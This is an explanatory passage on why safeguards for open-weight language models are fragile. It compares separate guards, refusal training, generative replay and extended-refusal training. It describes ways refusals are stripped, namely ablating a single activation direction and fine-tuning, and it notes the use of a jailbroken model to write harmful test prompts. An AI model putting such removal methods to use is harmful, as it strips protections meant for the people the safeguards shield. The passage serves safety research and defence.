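A guard protects a copy of a model only if its operator runs the guard. Releasing Llama Guard alongside an open model helps honest businesses, but it doesn't stop someone from downloading the model and running it without the guard. An unrestricted copy can be quite useful. In FAR.AI's work, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of their harmful test requests and the sample answers for grading.

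The developer of an online service can respond to a new attack by updating the guard or retraining the model. But as FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* points out, a developer can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so an attack that works on those copies will keep working.

Refusal training has the advantage of being stored in the weights, so every copy of the model includes it. However, anyone with the weights can undo it. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one vector from the activations stops many models from refusing. Businesses can also weaken refusals by accident. In an experiment by Hahm and colleagues, ordinary training for coding tasks removed most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of risky requests. Research summarised by Young found that fine-tuning can erode safety when the new training data closely resemble the data used for safety training.

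Fine-tuning the protected model doesn't change a separate guard, so the guard still flags the same requests. It is a useful backup, but it may not make up for the refusals the model loses. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, adding Llama Guard 3 didn't restore the original refusal rate, but their own remedy, PING, did so without further training.

Other remedies change the training itself. In generative replay, the original model writes new safety examples, which the business mixes into its fine-tuning data. The business therefore doesn't need the developer's own safety data, which is rarely public. Generative replay only works if the business chooses to use it, so it can prevent accidental loss of safety behaviour but not deliberate removal. Extended-refusal training teaches the model to discuss the subject and explain its objections when it refuses. This is meant to spread the refusal over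 many tokens, so that removing a single direction from the activations does less damage. Extended refusals are built into the released weights and can make removal harder, but someone with the weights can still train the model to comply.
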